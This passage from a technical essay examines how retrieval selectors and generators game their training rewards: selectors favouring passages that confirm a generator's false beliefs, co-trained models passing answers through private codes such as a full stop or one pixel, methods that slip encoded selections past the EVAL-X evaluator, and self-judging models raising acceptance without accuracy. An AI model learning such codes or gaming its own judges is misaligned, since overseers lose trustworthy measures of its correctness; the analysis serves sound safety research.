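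The value of f also varies between questions. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false one on 84.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 53.8% of those about the most-viewed. When the prompt included its earlier answer, it followed the contradicting sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

That asymmetry favours truth-seeking. With separate values of f, a truth-seeking selector breaks even when

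(1 − k) × f(unknown) × t = k × f(known) × (1 − t)

For k = 0.6, Llama's two rates give a break-even point of t = 0.51 instead of 0.60, because distractors overturn its right answers less often than corrections replace its wrong ones. The other four models showed no statistically significant difference between the two rates.

These tests used one-sentence contexts, which are much simpler than retrieved passages. Some replies also fit neither of the model's two options. In a quarter of the conversations where DeepSeek first gave its own answer, it neither kept that answer nor adopted the new one.

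#### Agreeing and conflicting passages together

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) shows how far a passage that agrees with a model's answer can weaken a correction beside it. Each of eight models answered questions closed-book and wrote a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. The models read various mixtures of such passages and chose between their original answer, the alternative and "uncertain".

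With two conflicting passages and no agreeing one, GPT-4 kept its original answer in 8.9% of the PopQA cases where it chose one of the two answers. It kept its original answer in 65.4% of such cases with one passage on each side, and in about half with two conflicting passages and one agreeing passage. In terms of the model, adding one agreeing passage to one or two conflicting ones cut f from about 0.91 to between 0.35 and 0.50.

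Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) also found that models preferred evidence that matched their memory, and that they preferred answers that more passages supported. But some of the effect may come from how the passages were written. Only ChatGPT read conflicting passages that it had written itself, and with one passage on each side it kept its original answer 43% of the time. That is far above the 3.7% when it read only conflicting passages, but it does not show a preference for the agreeing side. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the agreeing passage came first and 83% when the conflicting passage came first.

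*Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested writing style more directly. It gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models one retrieved and one model-written passage for each question, using only questions where exactly one of the two passages led to a correct answer when used alone. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91% of cases correctly when that passage was the model-written one, but 18% when it was the retrieved one.

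The study then kept only the questions on which the model-written passage, the retrieved passage and the closed-book answer all differed, to rule out agreement with memory as the cause. The preference for model-written passages remained. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 gave the answer from the passage it had written 68% of the time and the answer from the retrieved passage 13% of the time. Across the reported pairings of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as writer and reader, the output matched the closed-book answer in only about 1% to 3% of cases. A generator can therefore reward a selector for supplying text in the style it prefers, even when the answer in that text is wrong and memory plays almost no part.

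Passage splitting also contributed to the preference for model-written passages. When the researchers cut these passages out of longer texts, as retrieval systems do with documents, Llama 2 13B's preference for them on Natural Questions fell by more than half. A correct passage that begins or ends in the middle of an explanation may receive a lower reward than a complete but false one.

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to current models, but in training, the reward for a correcting passage still depends on what else the selector supplied. If an agreeing passage reduces f from 0.9 to 0.35, truth-seeking's lead over agreement in the first worked example shrinks from 0.18 to 0.07. Truth-seeking still earns more, but the selector has much less incentive to look for corrections.

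#### Passages with no answer

Many generators do not keep their closed-book answer after reading a passage that contains no answer. In 2023 tests by Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT gave its closed-book answer in 9.8% of cases after reading one irrelevant passage and answered "uncertain" in 72%. Llama 2 7B gave its closed-book answer in 6.3% of cases and usually picked an irrelevant answer instead.

Pham and Tran more recently ran a pilot on complex web questions whose retrieved facts lacked the answer. A model answered 35.4% of the questions correctly without the retrieved facts, but only 2.2% to 8.7% with them, depending on the prompt. Pham and Tran later found their scoring rule too lenient, so they repeated the test with stricter scoring on a new benchmark called GRACE.

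GRACE tests each question with three sets of facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia: one intact, one missing the fact that gives the answer, and one with a false fact in its place. The prompt explicitly allowed the generator to use its own knowledge. When the fact was missing, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was still correct on 66.2% of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book, and Llama-3.1-8B on 68.3%. These losses are much smaller than in the pilot. With the false fact, the figures fell to 8.2% and 12.0%. Qwen mostly repeated the false fact, while Llama mostly declined to answer. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports a similar loss on another set of questions, where misleading passages cut accuracy from 25.8% to 8.1%.

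These results provide measured rewards to replace the invented ones for known questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reward is 0.81 with the intact facts, 0.68 with the answer missing and 0.12 with a false answer. Supplying the answer now gets a higher reward than omitting it, so the reward does teach the selector something about finding answers. But omitting the answer lowers the reward by only 13 points, while supplying a false one lowers it by another 56, so most of what a selector can gain on known questions still comes from avoiding passages that contradict the generator.

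Decoding methods that make the generator rely more on its context widen that gap. With AdaCAD, one such method, Llama's accuracy on the known questions rose to 92.8% when the facts were intact, but its rate of wrong answers when given a false fact rose from 19.9% to 69.7%. Using such a method during training increases the reward for good evidence but also makes the generator easier to mislead.

How much agreement pays therefore depends on the kind of mistake a truth-seeking selector makes. Suppose its misses are passages with no answer rather than distractors, and let s be the share of right closed-book answers that survive such a passage. Its reward is then

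t[f + (1 − f)k] + (1 − t)sk

If s = 1, a truth-seeking selector beats an agreeing one whenever it finds any correct passages. With s = 0.67, close to the GRACE results, and k = 0.6 and f = 0.9 as before, it needs to find the correct passage only about 35% of the time, compared with 60% when the pool contained distractors. A pool of merely unhelpful passages is therefore much less likely to favour agreement than one full of confident errors.

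GRACE also allows a rough check of the simpler rule that t must exceed k. Pham and Tran score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0. If we interpolate between their scores for intact and false facts, Qwen scores higher with the facts than closed-book once about 47% of the fact sets are correct. This is close to its closed-book accuracy of 43%, where the rule puts the break-even point. For Llama the break-even point is about 26%, well below its closed-book accuracy of 40%, because it usually refuses to answer when the facts are false and this scoring does not penalise refusals. RRPO's reward gives a refusal −1, the lowest possible score, so Llama would need a larger share of correct passages before reading them improved its score under that reward.

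## What changes when the generator is trained together with the selector?

A generator trained together with the selector can learn to infer the answer from which passages the selector picks, rather than from their content. The selector might work out the answer itself and pick passages that signal it to the generator, even if they don't support it. This can earn as much reward as picking good evidence.

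This fault differs from self-confirmation because the passages don't have to agree with the generator's closed-book answer or contain any answer at all. The best evidence for it comes from selective rationalisation, a line of research on classifiers that goes back to 2016. A selector picks a small part of an input, such as a few words from a review, and a predictor classifies the input from that part alone. Researchers want the selected part to explain the prediction. They usually train the two models together for accuracy and keep the selections short.

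### How a choice can carry the answer

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe how a selector can pass the label to the predictor in a simple code. The selector classifies a whole beer review as positive or negative, then passes on a full stop for positive or a comma for negative, and the predictor learns which label each mark stands for. The selector can encode the label just as well by position, sending the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration, meaning that the selection encodes the label through trivial details and leaves out the words that explain it.

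Their experiments show signs of it. In one version, they gave the selector the label a separate classifier had predicted from the full review. With about 10% of the words selected, the predictor's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% a model reached on full reviews. But the share of selected words that came from sentences annotators had marked as relevant fell from 86% to 68%. On a harder set of reviews, the selector left out most of the evidence: a new predictor that saw only the unselected words was 85.8% accurate, nearly matching the 87.0% from the selected words.

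In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a more extreme case with images of handwritten digits. They used L2X, an existing method that trains the selector and predictor together, and let the selector pass on one pixel out of 784. The predictor named the right digit in 96.0% of the test images, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. A single pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well, but the selector recognises the digit and picks a pixel whose location tells the predictor which one it is.

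Their Lemma 1 shows that this kind of training favours such codes. Suppose an input has D features (here, pixels) and belongs to one of K classes, the features determine the class without noise, and each extra selected feature increases a penalty. If K is no larger than D, the best solution selects at most one feature.

The proof counts the messages that a selection can send. Naming one of K classes requires at least K distinguishable selections. The number of ways to select at most n features is

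C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. For n = 1 the sum is 1 + D, which is enough whenever K ≤ D. The selector can therefore classify the input and send the one feature assigned to that class. The predictor looks up the class and is always right, so selecting more features could only increase the penalty. In the digit images, there are 785 possible messages for ten digits.

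The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It also assumes that the selector can determine the class from the full input, since otherwise it has nothing to encode. A further lemma covers uncertain labels, where different selections can encode different probabilities.

### How selection creates a correlation that the data lack

A predictor can learn to link a full stop with a beer review's sentiment, even though a full stop carries no information about whether the review is positive. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the predictor learns from the selector's samples, which can contain correlations that the original reviews do not.

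For example, take 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, each containing both a full stop and a comma. Knowing that a review contains a full stop leaves the chance that it is positive at 50%. Now suppose that an untrained selector happens to send the full stop for 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. Among the reviews for which it sends a full stop, the positive share is

275 / (275 + 225) = 55%

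The predictor starts to treat a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. The selector then gets slightly more reward for sending full stops from positive reviews, so the imbalance grows. Once it sends a full stop for 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, a selected full stop indicates a positive review with 90% probability, even though the reviews haven't changed.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily a predictor learns from uninformative text. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests the fragments contained little useful information.

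This is weaker evidence for a code than it seems. The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor may have memorised fragments. The selector also had no incentive to send the label. And the full-text predictor had never seen fragments in training, so 58% may understate how informative they were. In a similar task, Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on random 10% selections and got 65.7%. The experiment does show that a predictor will readily fit meaningless selections, which is the first step in the feedback loop. The one-pixel result is better evidence that the loop can produce a working code, because it holds on test images.

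### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to check what the selector leaves out. Yu and colleagues add a third model that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and give the selector the penalty

max(L(selected) − L(unselected) + h, 0)

where L is the prediction error and h is a required margin. The penalty disappears only when the unselected words predict the label worse than the selected ones by at least h. A selector that sends a comma leaves all the evidence behind, so it pays the penalty. For the selector that received a predicted label, this raised the share of words from relevant sentences from 68% back to 86%, and accuracy fell by only about one point. On the harder reviews, however, the unselected words still gave 73.6% accuracy.

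This penalty would be awkward to apply to retrieved documents. If ten passages in the pool give the same correct answer and the selector may choose only five, it has to leave out good evidence, and the penalty would penalize it for that ordinary redundancy.

Another approach is to have the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns text into vectors. The encoder then has to process full reviews as well as fragments, which makes it harder to specialise in trivial patterns. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on beer reviews, a shared encoder improved the overlap between selected words and human-marked words in seven of nine settings and worsened it in the other two, both about the beer's palate.

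Liu and colleagues' own method, A2I, trains an attacker to find the code. Given a negative review, the attacker looks for words that make the predictor call it positive. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", sending the full stop is enough. A2I then trains the predictor to give even odds on whatever the attacker sends. The attacker succeeded very often without this second step and about 50% of the time with it, as expected from guessing. Overlap with human-marked words, measured by F1, rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points across the nine beer settings. Each setting used a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be noise.

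The attacker can also find real evidence. A negative review may praise one aspect of a beer, and A2I then trains the predictor to give even odds on genuine praise. Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor will still give praise at least a 75% chance of meaning "positive", provided that praise is more common in positive reviews. Applying the method to a system that writes answers would take further work, because even odds have no obvious equivalent when the possible answers are unlimited. A developer might instead train the generator to answer "I don't know".

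#### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning the code. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor trains on random subsets of the input, with each feature included with probability one half. Because the subsets are random, the choice of features carries no information about the label, and the predictor can learn only from the features' values. The selector trains against this predictor but does not affect the predictor's training.

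EVAL-X applies the same idea to evaluating other methods. It is a separate predictor, trained on random subsets of the input, that then classifies from the selections under test. It should classify accurately when a selection contains real evidence and fail when the selection is a private code. EVAL-X must never train on the selections themselves, because it could then learn the code too.

| Method | Predictor trains on | Accuracy with its own predictor, % | Accuracy with EVAL-X, % |
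|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | The selector's choices | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | The selector's choices | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | The selector's choices | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | Random subsets | 93.8 | 86.7 |

These results are for handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%. BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it copies REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the two models together. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is therefore mostly due to joint training, though they also used different penalties for selecting pixels. On chest X-rays, the three joint methods fell to between 52% and 54% under EVAL-X, close to guessing between a normal and an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis, and almost always put REAL-X first.

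EVAL-X is trained on random subsets that contain about 392 of the 784 pixels, so it is almost never trained on a single pixel. Its 11.4% on L2X's selections may therefore be partly due to unfamiliar input. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than those models but broadly preserved the differences between methods. This result is reassuring for small inputs but is weak evidence about inputs with hundreds of features.

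#### Getting past EVAL-X

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods that got encoded selections past EVAL-X. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.) Both methods first use a classifier to decide whether a film review is positive, then choose the words.

In one method, Hsia and colleagues select the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 61.5% accuracy with one token, 77.6% with five, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred, compared with the classifier's 92.5%. They count a drop of more than 10% as detection, a threshold they chose themselves. By that standard, EVAL-X detected the selections of one and five tokens but not those of ten or a hundred.

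Whether these selections are a code is debatable, because words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, and any reader can understand them. But the verdict comes first, and the selection then leaves out evidence against it. This resembles self-confirmation more than the comma code does. An independent evaluator is good at exposing a private code, but one-sided evidence can lead it to the same verdict.

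The other method exploits EVAL-X directly. It searches the review for a single token that makes EVAL-X predict the desired label, and EVAL-X's accuracy on the selected tokens then exactly matches the classifier's. Someone without access to EVAL-X can train several imitations and select tokens on which most of them agree. With 50 tokens, this gave 83.0% accuracy under the real EVAL-X, again just within the threshold.

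### Could a document system learn such a code?

Some document systems train the selector and generator together. In *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) list Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2023, as an earlier example. Their own system, DRO, trains both components on the same signal. *Rethinking the Reranker* alternates between training the selector and training the generator.

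For each question, DRO starts with 20 retrieved passages. The selector, a language model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, writes eight alternative lists of five passages. The generator, a separate copy of the same pretrained model, then determines the weight of each list z:

weight(z) = P(a | q, z) / (sum of P(a | q, z′) over all eight lists)

As before, q is the question and a is the reference answer. If there were only two lists, and the reference answer had probability 0.30 with the first and 0.10 with the second, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. The selector learns to write the highly weighted lists, and the generator learns to produce the reference answer from them. The updated generator then sets the weights for the next round. The formula includes no check that the passages support the answer, so the loop has the same basic structure as the one that produced the comma code.

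Training both models worked better than training only one. With Mistral-7B, the full system scored 51.0 F1 on Natural Questions, compared with 48.7 when the generator was frozen and 46.8 when the selector was frozen. On HotpotQA, the corresponding scores were 47.9, 43.1 and 44.6. The scores alone can't show whether a code between the two models contributed to these gains.

#### Why a code is harder to learn with documents

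Unlike selective rationalisation, DRO always selects five passages. Lemma 1 depends on a penalty for selecting more, which makes a one-feature code better than a longer piece of evidence. Without that penalty, a code has no advantage when the pool contains a passage that gives the answer. A code could still increase the reward when the pool has no such passage, because selecting evidence can't do so then.

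Open-ended answers are also harder to encode in the choice of passages. Picking out one answer from a million takes about 20 bits of information. A choice of five passages out of 20 can carry about 14 bits, or 21 if their order counts, so capacity is a smaller obstacle than decoding. A pixel's position means the same thing in every image, but the pool of passages changes with every question, and a generator that sees only the selected passages has no information about which ones the selector rejected. The code would have to rely on features the generator can see, such as the passages' length, source or order.

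A pretrained generator can also read from the start, so it can earn reward immediately by copying an answer from a passage. A code earns no reward until both models have begun to learn it. This should make codes less likely, but pretraining didn't protect the classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested. When they built the shared-encoder method on BERT, a pretrained language model, the selected words matched human-marked words only about half as well as when they used a simpler network (26 F1 against 51 for reviews of a beer's appearance). BERT is far smaller than today's generators and doesn't write answers, so this result suggests a risk but doesn't establish that they would behave the same way.

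Codes seem most plausible when only a few answers are possible. One of DRO's test questions asks which of two games, Strange Synergy or Qwirkle, is a card game published by Steve Jackson Games, so one bit is enough to answer it. A selector that can identify the right game could put the passage about it first, and the generator could learn to name whichever game comes first, even if no passage mentions the publisher. The same could happen on an open-ended question if the generator has already narrowed the answer to two candidates.

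#### What the co-trained systems' results show

When Shi and colleagues shuffled the selected passages before the generator read them, exact match changed by −0.08 points on Natural Questions and +0.17 on HotpotQA, while F1 fell by 0.60 and 0.44. This is evidence against a code based on passage order. If a tenth of the questions had relied on which of two passages came first, shuffling would have reversed half of those pairs and lowered exact match by about 5 points. But a code could also be based on which passages the selector chose, and shuffling doesn't change that.

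DRO's selector clearly learned something about finding evidence. On Natural Questions, it increased how often the top passages contained the correct answer by 17.78% on average over the initial retriever. On NovelEval, a newer test set intended to limit overlap with training data, recall in the top three rose from 32.9% to 74.1%. A selector that used arbitrary passages as a code for the generator would not produce these gains. Its selections could still mix evidence with a code, as the beer-review selections apparently did.

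In another experiment, an outside model, Qwen-2.5-7B, looked for sentences in the selected passages that justified DRO's answer, and the generator tried again if there weren't enough. Exact match rose by 1.4 points on Natural Questions and 2.5 on HotpotQA. Shi and colleagues report only this change in accuracy, not how often the outside model found no support for a correct answer, which would be the most informative figure for detecting a code.

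*ReSuMe* (Makroo, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a retriever and training a model that summarises documents for it. The summariser is rewarded when its summary matches relevant queries better than the original document did, and the retriever then trains on the new summaries. This is only partly comparable to training a generator with its selector, because no model answers questions and the reward measures retrieval rather than the correctness of an answer.

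The results show how much two models can adapt to each other. The main retrieval score (MRR@10, which is higher when the first relevant document ranks nearer the top) was 0.266 with the original documents. It fell to 0.234 with summaries from an untrained summariser, and training the summariser alone raised it only to 0.235. Training the retriever and summariser in turn raised it to 0.301. The retriever may simply have needed training on summaries, as Makroo and colleagues argue, or the summaries may have acquired features that help this retriever in particular. Testing the summaries with a retriever that wasn't involved in the training would help to separate the two explanations.

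Neither DRO nor ReSuMe reports a test for a private code. Evidence from classifiers makes the risk credible but doesn't show that either system has one.

#### Memorised answers and frozen generators

Joint training can also encourage self-confirmation without any code, because the generator may memorise the training answers. In the first worked example of the simple reward model, truth-seeking's lead over agreement, f(t − k), was 0.18 with a closed-book accuracy k of 0.6. If memorisation raises k to 0.9 on the training questions, the lead becomes −0.09, so agreement earns more reward on those questions. On new questions k may still be 0.6, in which case a selector that has learned to agree will do worse than one that looks for evidence.

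Freezing the generator stops it from memorising or learning a new code, but a selector can still exploit what the generator already does. Hsia and colleagues' search for single tokens worked on an EVAL-X with fixed weights, and training a selector on a frozen generator's feedback is a slower version of the same search. The imitation experiment suggests that separately trained copies of a model share some of these weaknesses. Replacing the generator after training might therefore not remove them, especially if the replacement shares a general preference, such as for passages that repeat the question's wording.

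## What changes when the generator marks its own answers?

When the generator marks its own answers, a selector can earn full reward for confirming a false belief. A correct reference answer prevents this, because "malaria" then earns no reward on the Tesla question, whatever passage the selector supplied. Without a reference answer, the generator can only compare "malaria" with its existing beliefs, which produced that answer.

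### When the reward favours the worse selector

In the extreme case, the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the generator's closed-book answer. As in the earlier example, we assume that closed-book accuracy is k = 0.6, the generator follows its passage with probability f = 0.9, and a truth-seeking selector picks a correct passage with probability t = 0.8.

An agreeing selector never changes the generator's answer, so the judge accepts every answer, although only 60% are true. With a truth-seeking selector, the judge accepts the answer if the generator ignores the passage, or if it follows a correct passage that agrees with a correct closed-book answer:

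self-marked reward for truth-seeking = (1 − f) + fkt = 0.1 + 0.432 = 0.532

This assumes that distractors never repeat the generator's own error. If they always did, the reward would still be only 0.604.

| Selector | True accuracy (the reward with reference answers), % | Reward when the generator marks itself, % |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 60 | 100 |
| Truth-seeking, t = 0.8 | 78 | 53 |
| Truth-seeking, t = 1 | 96 | 64 |

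With reference answers, agreement received a higher reward only when t was below k. When the generator marks its own answers, agreement receives a higher reward even than a selector that always finds the correct passage. The difference is f(1 − kt), so it grows as the generator relies more on its passages.

The updates on individual questions also change sign. When the selector was equally likely to pick the cholera passage, the malaria page or the father's promise, grading against reference answers gave updates of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Under this judge, the rewards are 0.1, 1 and 1, so the updates are −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1.

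Most real judges would be less extreme, because their input includes the passages. Suppose that when a passage supports an answer that contradicts the judge's closed-book belief, the judge accepts the answer with probability g. The truth-seeking selector then earns a reward of 0.532 + 0.468g. At g = 1 both selectors earn 100%, so the reward no longer penalises corrections, but it doesn't favour them either. To favour them, the judge would have to reject some false answers that a passage supports, which requires information from another source.

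A different model might have that information. Suppose it judges from memory and accepts only its own answer. Let m be the share of the generator's known questions that the judge also gets right, n the share of the unknown questions that the judge gets right, and s the share of unknown questions on which both models make the same error. Truth-seeking's lead over agreement is then

0.288n − 0.108m − 0.36s

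The truth-seeking selector corrects an error on 28.8% of all questions, spoils a right answer on 10.8% and removes a wrong answer on 36%. If m = 0.8 and the models never share an error, truth-seeking helps only when the judge gets more than 30% of the unknown questions right. If the models share the same error on a fifth of the unknown questions, the judge must get more than 55% right. A second model therefore helps only if it knows much that the generator doesn't.

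### Evidence from models that mark themselves

A model trained on its own verdicts can learn to get more answers accepted without getting more of them right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems to give answers that the same model judged correct. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the reference answer, the acceptance rate did not inflate in this way.

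Judges from other model families helped only partly. A panel of three that had to agree unanimously to accept an answer still passed 55% of the wrong answers. The damage was much smaller for models that reasoned step by step and were usually right. Zhou proves that the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the model's error rate. The agreeing selector in the worked example reaches that limit, with a gap of 100 − 60 = 40 points.

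Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This worked because Zhou had deliberately restricted the reasoning of the model in training, so the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that model got wrong. The judge would have no such advantage on a question of fact. A generator asked to commit to an answer about Tesla's illness would say "malaria", and the remedy would recreate the judge from the worked example.

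Self-marking doesn't always fail. *Better, Faster* (2026) replaces reference answers with the answer a reasoning model gives most often. It reports an average gain of about 6% and results only slightly worse than with reference answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists earlier work in which training without reference answers collapsed, reinforced the model's preferences or lost the correct answer. It examines whether errors in rewards computed without reference answers share a common component across a batch of questions. Errors that don't share one should largely cancel out. Self-confirmation errors would share one, because each of the generator's false beliefs pushes the selector in the same direction, towards agreement with the generator.

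### Where the generator's belief enters real systems

Some methods sound self-marked but use reference answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, describe "self-aligned" training for a model that extracts evidence from retrieved passages. The model learns from its own sampled extracts, but other models score them. One checks that the extract is faithful to the passage, and another measures how much the extract e raises the probability of the reference answer a:

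helpfulness = P(a | q, e) / [P(a | q, e) + P(a | q)]

An extract that raises the true answer's probability from 2% to 20% scores 0.91, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. An extract that reinforces a wrong answer scores above 0.5 only if it also makes the true answer more likely. With Llama 2 as the generator, the extracts raised exact match on Natural Questions from 43.8% to 45.5%, using about an eighth of the text. With Flan-T5, however, F1 on HotpotQA fell slightly.

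*ReSCORE* (2025) is "label-free" only in that it needs no relevance labels. It still uses reference answers, because it trains a retriever on the probability of the question and the reference answer given each document. Including the question guards against documents that match the answer by chance. For a question about Pixar whose answer is 2006, scoring by the answer's probability alone ranked a document titled "2006 FIFA World Cup" above the real evidence.

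The support scores in *ARL2*, by contrast, do depend on a language model's judgment, but ChatGPT's own beliefs affect the scores only if they influence how it reads the passage. For example, when the question is who wrote the song "When I Was 17", ChatGPT gives no credit to a paragraph that describes the song without naming the writer. The training data also reduce the risk, because ChatGPT writes many of the questions from a passage that answers them, and evidence marked by human annotators counts as full support.

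*ARL2* reports accuracy gains over earlier methods of 5.4% on Natural Questions and 4.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Still, a judge of support should give the malaria page and the cholera passage the same label, as when g = 1. To save money, the method also lets the retriever label groups of questions on which its scores are high, so its confident mistakes can become training data.

#### Drafting an answer first

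Asking a model to draft an answer before it chooses passages lets its beliefs influence the choice more directly. But Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?*, found that drafting first improved ChatGPT's choice of useful passages in most formats. ChatGPT could see the passages while drafting, so a good passage could correct a false belief before the choice.

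A fluent false passage could also mislead the draft. Even without a draft, ChatGPT's choices scored 64 F1 on Natural Questions but 47 on Bing questions. The researchers made the false passages for Natural Questions by swapping a name or date, while a language model wrote coherent false passages for the Bing questions. The two question sets differ in other ways, so how the false passages were written may explain only part of the gap.

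*Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a selector, UtilityQwen, on such judgments. The prompt tells a large model, Qwen3-32B, to answer from the passages "or your own knowledge" and then select the useful ones. UtilityQwen, which has 1.7 billion parameters, learns to imitate both steps from 100,000 search queries, without reference answers. It works through 100 candidate passages in overlapping batches, carrying some of the passages it chose into the next batch and drafting a new answer each time. A false first draft could therefore determine which passages are available to support the second.

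The judgments here come from Qwen3-32B, while the generators are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, UtilityQwen beat the best result from a relevance ranker of the same size by 3.9 points of F1 with Llama and 1.5 with Qwen. On Natural Questions, it did not significantly beat the ranker's best setting. If the HotpotQA gain came from judgments that Qwen models share, the Qwen generator should have gained more than Llama. This is only weak evidence against self-confirmation, because long lists of passages also hurt Llama more, so it had more to gain from a selector that trims them.

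One possible safeguard is to require new information. In their study of model-specific utility, Zhang and colleagues used a prompt that counts a passage as useful only if its information is not already part of the model's knowledge. A model whose own answer is "malaria" should then reject the malaria page and keep the cholera passage. The rule depends on the model correctly identifying what it already knows, and it also discards passages that would let a person check a correct answer.

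#### Using confidence as the mark

Other systems favour passages that make the generator more confident. *LLM-Confidence Reranker* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does this without training. For each passage, a language model answers the question ten times, and its confidence is the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. In an illustration with five answers, the model names Trump as US president three times without a passage, and five times after reading about his 2025 inauguration. After a false passage naming Elon Musk, the largest group shrinks to two, so the method labels the passage harmful. The model's most common answer was right here, but if it had been wrong, a passage that corrected it and divided the answers would have looked just as harmful.

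A passage that the model always follows scores 100% confidence whatever it claims, though, so a high score does not mean the passage agrees with the model's original answer. If each answer follows the cholera passage with probability f = 0.9, about nine in ten will say "cholera", compared with ten in ten saying "malaria" after the malaria page. The method sorts passages into three broad confidence bins and keeps the original order within each, so this difference may not change the ranking. It could matter with a model that follows passages less often. At f = 0.5, the largest group of matching answers after the cholera passage would average only about six in ten.

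The method reorders passages only when closed-book confidence is low. When confidence is high but the answer is wrong, it keeps the original ranking, which at least does no further harm. But on Natural Questions with plain BM25, performance was best at the highest threshold, where the method reorders passages unless all ten closed-book answers agree.

Song and colleagues report relative gains of up to 20.6% in NDCG@5, a measure of how well the top five results are ordered by relevance, when BM25 supplies the candidates. The largest gain came with a weak reranker, and the average gain for BM25 alone was 3%. They report no declines, but none were possible because they chose the best thresholds for each setting and one choice switches the method off. The scores measure relevance, so they can't show whether answers improved.

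In *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*, Jin and Lu (2025) train a reranker on a similar signal. A small classifier uses Llama 3 8B's internal state just before the model answers to predict whether the answer will be right. The classifier is trained on 2,000 questions with reference answers, all of which Llama answered closed-book, without any passages. It then labels passages without using reference answers, marking a passage as good if it raises Llama's predicted confidence above the closed-book level. Because the classifier's training included no examples of a passage misleading Llama, it may label the malaria page as good if the page makes Llama more confident in its wrong answer.

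With three passages per question, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 62.2% to 66.9%. Three other comparisons with Llama showed gains of 0.8 to 1.4 points, while the changes for Qwen2.5-7B ranged from −0.8 to +1.5 points. The correctness signal clearly carries some useful information, although part of the gain could come from avoiding passages that cause Llama to change correct answers to wrong ones. The reranker could produce a benefit specific to Llama by learning either which answers Llama already tends to give or which passages Llama can reliably extract answers from.

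Jin and Lu's method can also skip retrieval when closed-book confidence is high. This avoided 7.1% of retrievals and slightly raised accuracy, but when the generator is confidently wrong, there is no retrieved text to correct it.

#### A search agent that judges itself

*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete self-marking loop among these systems. A single model writes questions, searches for answers and judges those answers. In preliminary tests with Qwen2.5-7B, rewards from a model judge led to better answers than rewards for matching the reference answer's text, and results were best when the judge shared the search agent's weights.

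This is a reason not to treat the worked example as a general forecast. The judge could use search, so it did not have to rely only on its closed-book beliefs, and text matching may reject correct answers that are worded differently. But when Sun and colleagues froze the judge in the full system, the question writer learned to exploit its blind spots and progress stalled. Continuing to train the judge reduced the problem, and adding a little real verification data late in training raised the best performance the system could reach. We cannot tell from higher accuracy whether the agent's searches also came to favour the model's existing beliefs.

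### When the generator also writes the passages

A generator's own answer can also influence which passages enter the candidate pool. In query expansion, a language model adds text, sometimes a draft answer, to the question before the search. If the draft contains "malaria", BM25 will favour pages containing that word, and the cholera passage may never reach the selector. *ReSCORE* uses generated text more cautiously. Its generator condenses the retrieved documents into one sentence and writes the next query from what is still missing, so the new query depends at least partly on evidence.

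A system may also write its answers back to the document collection. Suppose the pool holds one passage saying cholera and one saying malaria, and the selector can't tell which is right, so it picks the cholera passage half the time. If the system adds three passages repeating "malaria", a random choice picks the cholera passage only one time in five. A judge that reads the passages no longer offers much protection, because the generator wrote passages that support its own answer.

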